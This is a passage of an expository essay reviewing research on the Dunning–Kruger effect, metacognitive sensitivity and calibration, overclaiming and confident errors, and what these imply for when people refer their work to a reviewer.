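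This prediction contradicts the Dunning–Kruger pattern, so Dawson and de Meza had to explain the pattern away. In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), an article for general readers, they describe starting from the idea of sorting people by their expectations instead of their scores. Luck on a test can't affect a forecast made beforehand, so a lucky student and an unlucky one who expected the same score stay in the same group.

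On its own, sorting people by self-estimate instead of score replaces one distortion with another. Eric Gaze and his colleagues simulated people with random scores and random self-estimates. The quarter with the highest self-estimates overestimate themselves, because on average they think they beat 87.5% of the group and actually beat 50%. Anyone whose estimate is too high for some passing reason will tend to land in the high-estimate group and look overconfident there.

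Dawson and de Meza say they avoided this by treating randomness in scores and in predictions equally. They applied their method to one of the largest modern replications of the 1999 experiments, with several thousand participants. That description fits the work of Jansen and colleagues. They report that people with high expectations performed better and were also more overconfident. The University of Bath, where Dawson works, announced that the more able "tend to be the most overconfident".

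The first half of that finding is not new. Dawson and de Meza write that the 1999 paper described the least competent people as the most confident, but its low scorers in fact ranked themselves below its high scorers. The second half is the real challenge, and it depends on what counts as noise. Suppose two students are equally skilled, and one predicts 12 out of 20 while the other predicts 16. The difference might be random and disappear if they were asked again, or the second student might be more overconfident. Researchers who have only one score and one prediction from each person have to assume one explanation or the other.

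Sorting people by the score they expect also doesn't reverse the pattern in every study. In the Maastricht exam, the figures that Feld and colleagues report imply that students who expected one grade point more got about 1.26 points more on average. Those who expected a 6 got about 5.1, and those who expected an 8 got about 7.6, so the students with higher expectations were less overconfident. Correcting for random error in their predictions would strengthen this result, because such error makes students with higher expectations look more overconfident.

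Less skilled people are more overconfident if self-assessed skill rises by less than one point for each extra point of real skill. Feld and colleagues used first-year grades to correct for luck in the exam and estimated a rise of 0.4 points among Maastricht students, so the less skilled were still more overconfident. Random error in the students' predictions doesn't bias this estimate, because it only adds scatter around the line.

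The signalling theory could be right even if the reanalysis is wrong, and if so, it gives people a reason to avoid self-escalation. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, de Meza says that "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated". If that is true of a workplace, people who ask a colleague to check their work risk being underestimated. De Meza adds that people "talk confidently but act cautiously", and that their caution usually stays hidden. A doctor who behaved like this would quietly look something up and avoid phoning a senior colleague. That may be enough when the answer is in a book, but it doesn't provide a second person's judgement.

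### Disagreements about facts and about words

To sort out these disputes, it helps to go back to the imaginary people who all rank themselves by one optimistic rule, moving a quarter of a point for each point of true rank. Suppose that the test measures their skill perfectly and that their estimates scatter equally at every level. Whether they show the Dunning–Kruger effect depends on whose definition one uses:

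| Source | What counts as the effect | Do these people show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feld and colleagues | Overconfidence falls as skill rises | Yes, by 0.75 points for each point of rank |
| Gignac and Zajenkowski | Low scorers' estimates scatter more, or the line bends | No |
| Gignac | Low scorers' estimates lie above the straight line | No |
| Adamecz and colleagues | Self-ratings follow ability more closely among abler people | No |

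Dunning and Gignac could know everything about these people and still disagree about whether they show the effect, because they mean different things by it. Dunning means the overestimation at the bottom when he says that corrections dampen the effect "only a little", and Gignac means the bend when he calls it negligible, so both statements can be true of the same data. An employer deciding whether to rely on people's own ratings should care more about the overestimation, since the bottom quarter in this example rank themselves far too high whether the line bends or not. The bend matters more to someone who wants to know whether low scorers have a defect that others lack.

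Gignac and Zajenkowski found no sign that self-knowledge improves with ability, while Adamecz and colleagues, who ran the same models, found that it does. Their samples and measures differ so much that each finding could be correct for its own data. Feld and colleagues and Dawson and de Meza disagree about whether overconfidence rises or falls with skill. Researchers could settle this by giving several thousand people two independent tests of the same skill and asking them to predict their score on one. For now, Feld and colleagues' Maastricht result deserves more weight because they had a second measure of skill and did not have to assume how much of the variation was noise. But a sample of 67 economics students is weak evidence for a claim about people in general.

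## Whether poor performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones

Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from asking each person for a single guess about their total score or rank. But people who misjudge their total may still have doubted exactly the answers they got wrong. Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about Covid-19 and asked them to rate their knowledge out of 10. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but ratings averaged close to 7 at every level, so the weakest looked the most overconfident. The visitors also rated how certain they were of each answer, and on this measure the weakest were considerably less certain than the strongest. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that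 researchers should ask about each answer instead of the total.

Being less certain overall doesn't tell a person which answers to hand over, though. That takes good resolution.

### How to score confidence

Suppose Ruth and Paul each answer 100 puzzles by choosing left or right, and say after each one whether they are sure or unsure. Both answer 80 correctly.

| | Right and sure | Right and unsure | Wrong and sure | Wrong and unsure |
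|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 64 | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| Paul | 64 | 16 | 14 | 6 |

If they pass their unsure answers to a reviewer, Ruth hands over 11 of her 20 mistakes and Paul only 6 of his. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals, describes the difference with four measures:

- *d′* ("d-prime") is how well a person tells the two kinds of puzzle apart. It equals z(share of "left" puzzles answered "left") − z(share of "right" puzzles answered "left"), where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If Ruth and Paul are equally good at both kinds, the shares are 80% and 20%, so each has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who tosses a coin has a d′ of 0.
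- *Meta-d′*, or metacognitive sensitivity, is the d′ that would produce a person's confidence ratings if they made perfect use of the information behind their answers. It is about 1.7 for Ruth and 0.6 for Paul.
- *Metacognitive efficiency* is meta-d′ divided by d′. Ruth's is about 1, and Paul's is a little under 0.4. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that a value of 0.7 would mean that 30% of the evidence available for the answer is lost when the person rates their confidence.
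- *Metacognitive bias* is a person's general tendency to be confident. Researchers average the person's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, then take the midpoint, so that people don't look more confident merely because they got more right. Ruth is sure of 80% of her right answers and 45% of her wrong ones, which gives 62.5%. Paul's figure is 75%.

Ruth's efficiency is as good as the theory expects anyone's to be, but she is still sure of nearly half her mistakes because she judges an answer on the same impression that led her to choose it. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who is purely guessing between two options. Half of his answers will be right by luck, and he can't tell them from the wrong ones.

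Metacognitive sensitivity should therefore rise with skill even if everyone uses what they know equally well. A difference in efficiency would be more surprising, because it would mean that less skilled people also make worse use of what they know.

### Judging one's aim

McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019), in *Wise Up*, collected judgements of this kind in the dot-pointing experiments and in a similar task where people recalled a dot's position after a delay. They measured each person's skill in one block of trials. In a second block, people said after every attempt whether they had hit the target. Less skilled people were worse at telling their hits from their misses, but this contributed little to the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

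In a further experiment, less accurate people got bigger dots and more accurate people got smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The less accurate people then overestimated themselves no more than anyone else, although they were still worse at judging their individual attempts. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that differences in metacognition can add to the Dunning–Kruger pattern but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

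This result only partly supports critics of the dual-burden account. It shows that people can have poor insight into individual attempts without overestimating their total score. But everyone succeeded equally often, so success rates can't explain the remaining difference in insight, and the less skilled may have used their information less well. The finding may also apply only to pointing, where judging a hit depends on seeing where one's finger landed.

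### Confidence in 90 puzzles

McIntosh and colleagues applied the method to reasoning in 2022. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before they collected their data. The participants were 151 current and former students, mostly from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and two candidates to fill the gap. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds if the person hadn't answered.

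Participants did 48 baseline puzzles and then 90 test puzzles. Only the baseline puzzles measured their skill, so luck on the test puzzles didn't affect that measure. After each test puzzle, they rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfection).

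The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared anyway. More skilled people tended to overestimate their rank less (a correlation of −.57) and their score less (−.43). On average, people put themselves at the 58th percentile, but they underestimated their scores, guessing 62 when the true average was 78. They may have done so because they remembered how hard the earlier puzzles had felt. The best performers therefore underestimated their scores by more than the worst performers overestimated theirs.

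The table shows how the three confidence measures correlated with ability, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | d′ on the test puzzles | Skill on the baseline puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | .66 (.50 to .80) | .50 (.37 to .62) |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −.13 (−.29 to .05) | −.12 (−.28 to .05) |
| Metacognitive bias | .30 (.13 to .45) | .36 (.21 to .51) |

Poor performers were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were also less confident than good performers, contrary to their popular image. They showed no sign of making worse use of the information they had, and across the whole group meta-d′ was about equal to d′.

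Random error in d′ could hide a small rise in efficiency with ability, because d′ is the denominator of efficiency and errors in it push the correlation between the two downwards. Efficiency's correlation with baseline skill avoids most of this problem and came out the same. But efficiency is also a noisy measure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found that most had poor test–retest reliability, meaning that the same person's score changes a good deal between occasions. This noise weakens correlations, so the puzzles are good evidence against a large difference in efficiency but weaker evidence against a small one.

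The difference in sensitivity came mainly from how confident people were in their right answers. Average confidence in wrong answers was below 2.5 whatever people's ability, but the best performers were much more confident in their right answers than the worst performers were. The worst performers were only slightly more confident in their right answers than the best performers were in their wrong ones. Their problem on these puzzles was that they didn't know when they had succeeded. If they had referred every answer they doubted, they would have wasted a reviewer's time on many correct ones.

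McIntosh and colleagues go further and argue that the poorest performers' confidence was as low as it should have been. An average confidence of 2.3, near the middle of the scale, might look too high for people who did barely better than chance. But the best performers also averaged about 2.3 when they were wrong, so McIntosh and colleagues conclude that this is how people rate a puzzle that is too hard for them. This argument is less convincing, because strong performers doubted some of their wrong answers but felt sure of others, which makes their average too high a benchmark for doubt. The scale also used words instead of percentages, so the data can't show whether the poorest performers' confidence was low enough.

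### What produced the overestimates

Poor performers in this study had less insight into their answers and also overestimated themselves more. To test whether the poorer insight caused the overestimation, McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that might produce it. Skill could be linked to overestimation through people's scores on the test puzzles or through any of the three confidence measures. A negative figure means that a route contributes to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and a positive figure means that the route reduces the pattern.

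| Route | Rank estimates | Score estimates, full model | Score estimates, simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | −0.69 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Metacognition | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Total | −0.54 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

For ranks, performance accounted for the whole pattern, and metacognition slightly opposed it. For score estimates, metacognition accounted for about two-fifths of the pattern in the full model, in the direction Kruger and Dunning would predict, but this figure is so uncertain that the true value could easily be zero. When McIntosh and colleagues dropped the weakest routes from the model, as planned, metacognition's contribution reversed direction. The claim that metacognition opposes the pattern therefore rests mainly on the ranks.

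Performance is strongly linked to overestimation partly because overestimation is calculated from performance. McIntosh and colleagues accept this, and think that vague self-estimates and a general optimism about rank explain the rest. A supporter of Dunning could answer that the estimates are vague because people can't tell which of their answers are right. In that case, among people with the same score, those with lower metacognitive sensitivity should overestimate themselves more, but in the rank estimates they overestimated themselves slightly less.

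That is a problem for the dual-burden account, but the test is not very powerful. Sensitivity and performance were so strongly correlated that few people can have had similar scores but very different sensitivity. Some of the remaining difference in sensitivity must also have been noise, because the researchers estimated each person's meta-d′ from only 90 answers.

McIntosh and colleagues also tried models with no metacognitive routes and concluded that these were better by an "astronomically large" margin. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better, as with the BIC. But AIC can only compare models of the same data, and the simpler models left out whole variables. The AIC fell by roughly 1,300 to 1,400 for each variable removed, probably because there were fewer data to fit. The simpler models did fit well by other standards, so the conclusion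 may be right, but the AIC margin is little evidence for it.

### Dunning's reply

Dunning regards these results as "beautiful support for our original framework". In his 2026 interview with Nautilus, he described an unnamed study that matches this one. He said the researchers had statistically separated the ability to judge a performance from the ability to produce a good one, and then found that high performers were no better at judging. Before the separation, high performers were better at judging because their expertise helped with both. He said this is what the 1999 paper describes, and that "in real life, there is no separation".

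The two sides disagree partly because the dual-burden account has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, poor performers have less information about which of their answers are right. On the stronger reading, they also make worse use of the information they have. The puzzles support only the weaker reading. McIntosh and colleagues think the original paper implied the stronger one, because it said that the *skills* for doing and judging are often the same. They find the weaker reading uninteresting, since anyone who lacks the information to answer correctly will also lack the information to spot their errors.

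Dunning has the stronger argument here. His standard example, grammar, requires only the weaker reading, and that reading is important even though it is obvious. If a doctor makes poor diagnoses and can't tell which are wrong, making full use of the little she knows doesn't make her patients any safer.

But the dual-burden account also says that poor insight makes people overestimate themselves, and Dunning's reply doesn't show that. Someone who can't tell his right answers from his wrong ones might trust them all or doubt them all. Kruger and Dunning expected poor performers to trust their answers, but the weakest people in the puzzle study had little confidence even in the answers they got right.

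By March 2022, the two sides were closer on the weaker reading than the tone of the dispute suggests. McIntosh and Della Sala wrote in a reply to Dunning that month that they expected the poorest performers often to be the least able to tell their successes from their failures. They added that this would not make these performers overconfident or deluded.

### Low scorers who felt sure

In May 2026, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien presented the conference poster *How Single Mistakes Go Undetected By Low Performers*. They had given 383 undergraduates a 20-question multiple-choice English test and asked them to judge each answer. Low scorers were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers, which the researchers take as support for the dual-burden account.

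The dual-burden account depends most on this kind of result, and this one comes from a kind of task the account was meant to explain. But the published summary gives no averages and no comparison with high scorers. Low scorers may still have been a little less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and even a small difference would help them choose which answers to refer for review.

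The poster and the puzzle study may both be right, because they used different tasks. People who can't find the rule behind a grid of shapes usually know they haven't found it, but people who have learned a wrong rule of English can apply it without hesitation. In their 2022 paper, McIntosh and colleagues allow for such confident errors as special cases. These errors may be common in professional work, where people usually act on some rule.

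Knowledge tests don't always produce this kind of confidence. McIntosh and colleagues (2026) tested 537 British adults on biology and probability during the pandemic and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. People who knew less were less confident, even after the researchers allowed for how many answers they got right. The test didn't meet the assumptions needed to calculate meta-d′, so the study is better evidence about how confident people were than about how well they picked out their errors.

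Sensitivity doesn't always rise with performance either. In two exercises in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, on vaccine efficacy and p-values, clinicians who got fewer than 4 of 12 claims right were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than relatively good performers were. The good performers were very confident in both.

*Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, examined a different question, whether students know when their estimate of their own score is wrong. In it, 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates estimated their score on a course quiz and rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 5. The bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 on average and thought they had scored 71. Within this group, students with larger errors were more confident in their estimates. A student who was wrong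 by 40 points would be, on average, about 0.6 points more confident on the 5-point scale than one who was wrong by 10. In the top quarter, students with larger errors were less confident.

Coutinho and colleagues conclude that low performers are unaware that their estimates are biased. But the same result would appear if all students were simply more confident in their estimates when they gave themselves higher scores. Students in every quarter of the class showed this pattern, perhaps because both answers reflect a feeling that the quiz went well. In the bottom quarter, nearly all the large errors were overestimates, so the students with the largest errors tended to be those who gave themselves the highest scores. Students in the top quarter averaged 89, which left little room to overestimate, so the largest errors came from those who gave themselves the lowest scores. Confidence would then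 rise with error at the bottom and fall with it at the top, even if weak and strong students had equal insight.

The link was also weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in confidence among the bottom quarter. That group was less confident in its estimates than the top quarter, averaging 3.2 out of 5 against 3.9, but a tutor couldn't find the most mistaken of these weak students by asking who was unsure of their estimate. An earlier reanalysis by Fritzsche, Händel and Kröner, which Coutinho and colleagues cite, found that low performers' confidence hardly changed with the accuracy of their estimates.

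### What weaker sensitivity does to referral

Deciding well what to refer depends on metacognitive sensitivity, regardless of whether regression, optimism or poor insight produces the Dunning–Kruger graph. A person with low sensitivity will choose poorly even if their metacognitive efficiency is perfect.

Suppose three people each answer 100 two-option questions, and get 90, 75 and 60 of them right. All three have an efficiency of exactly 1 and are well calibrated, and their reviewer never errs. Under one rule, they refer the 30 answers they are least sure of. Under another, they refer every answer they are less than 75% sure of. Signal detection theory predicts these results:

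| Right answers | Mistakes caught by referring 30 | Mistakes left | Answers referred under the 75% rule | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 75 | 13 | 12 | 49 | 7 |
| 60 | 14 | 26 | 96 | 1 |

Picking 30 answers at random would catch 3 of the strongest person's mistakes and 12 of the weakest person's. The strongest person therefore gains a great deal by choosing the answers herself, while the weakest catches only two more mistakes by choosing his. A reviewer with limited time would do better to check more of the weakest person's work than to ask him to choose more carefully.

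Under the 75% rule, the weakest person leaves the fewest mistakes, because he rightly doubts nearly everything. But he refers 96 answers, so the reviewer does almost all his work. He also leaves so few mistakes only if his confidence is as low as it should be. If he were 80% sure of every answer, he would refer nothing and leave all 40 mistakes. The people who struggled with the grids of shapes could at least have asked for a lot of help, whereas the low scorers on the English test might have asked for none.

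### An experiment that could settle more of it

Researchers still need to find out whether less skilled people use their information less well on the tasks the dual-burden account was written for, and whether poor insight causes overestimation. Combining existing methods, they could measure each person's skill at grammar in one session, then set the difficulty of each person's questions in a second session so that everyone got about 75% right, as McIntosh and colleagues did with the size of the dots. With accuracy equal, any remaining difference in sensitivity would be a difference in efficiency. Participants would give their confidence in each answer as a percentage, so researchers could also check calibration. A third session would show whether each person's efficiency was stable.

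To test causation, the researchers would randomly assign half the participants to learn the relevant rules between sessions, as in Kruger and Dunning's Study 4. Everyone would then re-rate their earlier answers, estimate their total again, and choose a fixed number of answers to refer. There would need to be enough right and wrong answers to measure resolution, which the card puzzles did not provide. If the dual-burden account is right, trained people should get better at picking out their mistakes, and those who improve most should lower their inflated estimates most. As a control, some of the untrained participants would learn only how similar people usually score. If this corrected their estimates as well as training did, but didn't help them choose what to refer, the overestimation would look more like the result of a wrong initial assumption about scores than a failure to see errors.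 Reliably detecting a correlation of .15 between skill and efficiency would take about 350 people, more than twice as many as in the puzzle study.

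## Errors that come with no feeling of doubt

High scorers as well as low scorers can make confident errors, which are wrong answers they are so sure of that they see no reason to ask for a check. Psychologists have traced these errors to several causes, all of which would matter for self-escalation even if the Dunning–Kruger pattern were only regression to the mean.

### Wrong rules that always give an answer

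Suppose someone invests £100 in a bond that pays 5% a year, compounded annually. After 20 years it is worth £265 (100 multiplied by 1.05 twenty times), because each year's interest also earns interest. People who don't know about compounding tend to add £5 twenty times and get £200.

In research published in 2013, Williams, Dunning and Kruger asked people questions like this and had them estimate how likely each of their answers was to be right. According to Dunning's 2022 article, people who think money grows in a straight line are quite confident in their answers, while people without such a theory are more aware that they don't know. He adds that the Dunning–Kruger pattern is strongest where people have systematic misconceptions about a task, though he gives no figures.

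Someone who follows a wrong rule feels sure because they never get stuck. In his 2011 review, Dunning gives the example of children who think that 33 − 17 is 24 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Their method is clear and gives an answer to every subtraction problem. Using one method for similar problems is usually a good sign in arithmetic, so the children have some reason to trust their answers.

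In an earlier analysis of the card puzzles from the 1999 experiments, Williams and Dunning picked out the 36 students who had treated all ten puzzles in exactly the same way. Of these, 28 had used the right rule and solved every puzzle, and eight had used a wrong rule and solved none. People who use a wrong rule typically turn over both cards that the puzzle mentions, or only the first.

| | Solved all ten (28 students) | Solved none (8 students) |
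|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of score | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Own estimate of rank on the test (percentile) | 79 | 66 |
| Actual rank on the test (percentile) | 90 | 9 |

The students who solved none thought they had solved more than eight, whereas the bottom quarter as a whole guessed 5.5. Dunning calls the two groups indistinguishable in how favourably they saw their performance. That claim is too strong for the ranks, because eight people are too few to show whether a 13-point gap is real.

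Confidence might also cause consistency, since people who feel sure of a method have no reason to change it. To test whether consistency causes confidence, Williams and Dunning asked people to find the name "Nina", which the caricaturist Al Hirschfeld used to hide in his drawings. A computer uncovered each drawing one square at a time. One group saw the squares in the same order every time, and the other saw them in a different order for each drawing. The groups did equally well, but the first rated its performance more highly.

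On some questions, people are more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reports 16 experiments with two-option questions from several fields. The answer most people chose came with more confidence than the other answer, whether or not it was right. On questions that most people get wrong, a person who asks for review only when in doubt would therefore tend to send in right answers and keep wrong ones.

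Such questions are uncommon in a representative test, because people's beliefs are mostly adapted to the world they live in. Koriat thinks this is why researchers have so often found that people are good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone could do well on an ordinary test of self-monitoring and still feel no doubt when they misjudge an unusual case that looks ordinary, as Croskerry did with the forest ranger's chest pain.

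### Things that never come to mind

In all these examples, people gave an answer they could have doubted, but when people overlook something, they have no answer to doubt. Dunning imagines a couple making their house safe for a baby. They put gates on the stairs, wonder whether to cover the electrical sockets, find out that they should, and relax. It never occurs to them that the baby could strangle itself on the cord of a window blind.

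Caputo and Dunning (2005) studied omissions with Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a four-by-four grid of letters. Participants spent three minutes on each of three grids and then rated how well they had done. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words but had missed 154. Their guesses did not correlate significantly with the number they had missed (r = −.15).

The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to the words they had found and the words they had missed when they rated their own ability. Before people saw the full list, the weights were 0.63 for found words and 0 for missed words. Afterward, they were 0.59 and −0.29, so people counted missed words against themselves once they knew about them. In a follow-up study, people bet less money on beating another student after they learned what they had missed.

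The participants may have lowered their self-ratings too much, since nobody finds every word in three minutes and some had grids with far more words to miss. But *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that people's self-ratings became far more accurate once they knew about their omissions. The research involved hundreds of students and included other tasks, such as finding grammatical errors in a passage.

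The usual measures of self-monitoring don't capture omissions, because they are based on how confident people are in each answer they give. If a Boggle player is sure of every word she has written down and all of them are valid, her calibration is perfect, even if she has missed most of the words on the board. Similarly, a programmer may be right to trust every line of his code and not realise that it needs another line to handle an empty file.

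Caputo and Dunning found that people with advanced training also fail to notice what they have missed. They emailed psychology graduate students across the United States and asked them to criticise the methods of four studies containing varying numbers of deliberate flaws. The students' ratings of their own performance did not reflect the flaws they had missed. After learning what those flaws were, the students lowered their opinion of their skills in research methods, except for the skills they used in their own research. That exception is worrying, because their own research is where they would most often have to decide whether to ask for advice.

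Dunning thinks omissions also explain the results of a study of newly qualified doctors by Barnsley and colleagues (2004). All the doctors thought they could take blood from a vein well enough to teach others, but their tutors judged that nearly half still needed supervision. Eighty percent thought they could teach others to insert a catheter into a male patient's bladder, but the tutors thought that none of them could and that half still needed supervision to do it themselves. The tutors used a detailed list of standards, so some of the disagreement may have come from steps the doctors didn't know they were supposed to take.

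### Thinking one knows how things work

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
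3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Ratings did not fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and fell little or not at all for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films. So people don't overestimate all kinds of knowledge equally. Someone who tries to remember a capital city or the next step of a recipe finds out at once whether they can, but few people ever have to explain what happens inside a lock, so most don't find out whether they can.

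People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. If researchers ask people how well they understand a device's mechanism and people instead rate how well they can use it, they will give themselves a high rating and feel no doubt.

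This could mislead a worker whose task changes. An operator who has run a machine for years has good reason to be confident about using it. That confidence may carry over to modifying it, even though she has never had to know why it is built the way it is.

Access to information may have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may feel they know things they could easily get from a search engine or an AI model, and predicts that this illusion will grow as these tools become easier to use.

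### Recognising things that don't exist

Overclaiming means claiming to know about something that doesn't exist. In 2003, Paulhus and colleagues asked people about 150 topics, 30 of which they had invented. Dunning reports that people claimed some knowledge of 44% of the real topics and about 25% of the invented ones.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance in general, and then how much they knew about 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for people's actual financial knowledge.

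In another experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, researchers warned 49 people that some terms on a list were fake. Those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with fake terms such as "meta-toxins". The warning gave anyone who wanted to look clever a reason to be careful, so showing off is a less likely explanation for these claims.

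The researchers also changed how much people felt they knew about geography by giving some an easy quiz about famous American cities, some a hard quiz about obscure places, and the rest no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt they knew more, and were more likely than the others to say they knew of invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

The quiz raised people's general opinion of their knowledge, and that changed what they thought they knew about particular places, so global self-assessment can affect self-monitoring. A run of easy successes at work might likewise make someone less likely to notice that the next case is unfamiliar, though participants in this experiment had nothing at stake in their answers.

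Invented terms may feel familiar because people draw on related knowledge. Dunning cites a study by Graeff in which people claimed to know about fictitious brands. They did so more readily for Yamijitsu stereos and Barjolet cheeses than for Thompson drill bits, presumably because most people know something about Japanese electronics and French cheese. "Annualized credit" may feel familiar for the same reason, since anyone who knows a little about finance has seen both words.

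If a little knowledge is enough to create this feeling, a first course in a subject could increase overclaiming. Atir and Dunning found in *Learning More Than You Can Know* (2025) that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of invented terms than students who had taken a different class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The same happened with a class on psychology and law, and those students were still overclaiming more two years later.

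Students choose their classes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Atir and Dunning therefore randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even after accounting for their test scores. Atir and Dunning suggest that the training made people feel more expert and gave them a basic framework for coming up with plausible but wrong meanings for unfamiliar terms.

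Deeper knowledge seems to reduce overclaiming somewhat. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less, though they describe this protection as modest. It was stronger among people who thought of themselves as experts, who are otherwise the most likely to overclaim.

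These findings are compatible because learning raises both knowledge and the feeling of expertise, which have opposite effects on overclaiming. After an introductory course, the feeling of expertise may have grown faster than the knowledge. A new employee who has just finished basic training could then be less likely to ask a question than one with no training.

### Why experts may refer few of their mistakes

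In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Overall, the experts were less overconfident than non-experts. They were more confident in their right answers, but they were also at least as confident in their wrong ones. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right, not because they doubted their mistakes more.

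Han and Dunning also found that experts scored about as low as non-experts on Murphy's resolution, a measure of how much the share of right answers differs between groups of answers sorted by confidence. The highest possible score is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers a person gets right. That maximum is 0.25 for someone who gets half the answers right but only 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right. Experts who match non-experts on this measure may therefore be separating their right answers from their wrong ones better than the scores suggest.

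The result for wrong answers doesn't have this problem, but it compares different kinds of mistakes. Non-experts get many questions wrong because they have no idea what the answer is, and they often know they are guessing. As people learn a subject, they make fewer of these mistakes. The mistakes that remain are more likely to come from a wrong rule or a misleading question, and people who make them feel that they know the answer.

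An example with invented numbers shows what this does to self-escalation. A junior and a senior analyst each answer 100 questions and refer every answer they doubt to a reviewer who never errs:

| | Junior analyst | Senior analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she doubts | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong answers she is sure of | 10 | 8 |
| Total wrong before review | 50 | 12 |
| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | 80% | 33% |
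| Wrong after review | 10 | 8 |

The senior analyst makes about three-quarters fewer mistakes than the other analyst, but her reviewed work contains only a fifth fewer. She is still the better analyst and takes up much less of the reviewer's time. But someone who compared their work only before review would overestimate how much safer her finished work is.

In the previous section's signal-detection example, by contrast, the most skilled person was best at choosing what to refer. In that model, people make mistakes because their evidence is weak, and weak evidence makes them doubt. This fits a grid of shapes better than a field in which experts share a misconception. Which case is closer to real work probably varies by profession, but Han and Dunning's results suggest that misconceptions shared by experts deserve more attention than they get.

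An expert who rarely asks for help may be making few mistakes, or she may be unaware of the ones she makes. Her referrals can't show which, so someone has to check a sample of the answers she was sure of.

### What can prompt doubt

Asking people to explain how something works makes them less sure that they understand it, but the effect is smaller and less specific than it first appeared. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people from the United States and Canada. Participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again.

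After trying to explain a zip, people said they understood zips less well. They also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained, such as helicopters and, in the third experiment, how snow forms. The second and third experiments included a comparison group who only copied out a description of a room. Their ratings fell too, by about half as much in the second experiment as the ratings of people who had explained something. Much of the usual drop may therefore come from asking people the same question twice. In the second experiment, the difference from the comparison group for the explained item was only just significant (one-sided p = .046).

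The effect is modest. Ratings fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the comparison groups, which implies a fall of roughly a fifth for people who explained something. The generality of the decline matters more for self-escalation, because a general loss of confidence should lead people to refer more of their work without helping them choose the right parts.

There is some evidence that this loss of confidence changes what people do. Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which people tried and failed to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy. They then changed their opinion on the issue more when they heard what economists thought than when they heard what the public thought. Without first trying to explain something, people did not give the economists this extra weight. Trying to explain something unrelated, such as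 how a helicopter takes off, also had this effect. Listening to an expert opinion that has been provided is easier than seeking one out, but it is a step towards deferring.

Giving people a way to say they don't know can also help. Dunning reports surveys that asked Americans for their opinions on two fictitious laws, an "agricultural trade act" and a "monetary control act". When the survey had no "don't know" option, about 36% offered an opinion on each. With the option, 11% gave an opinion on the first and 14% on the second. Many of the people who would otherwise have answered must already have had some doubt, so the option probably did more to help them act on doubt than to create it. It didn't help the roughly one in eight who still gave an opinion.

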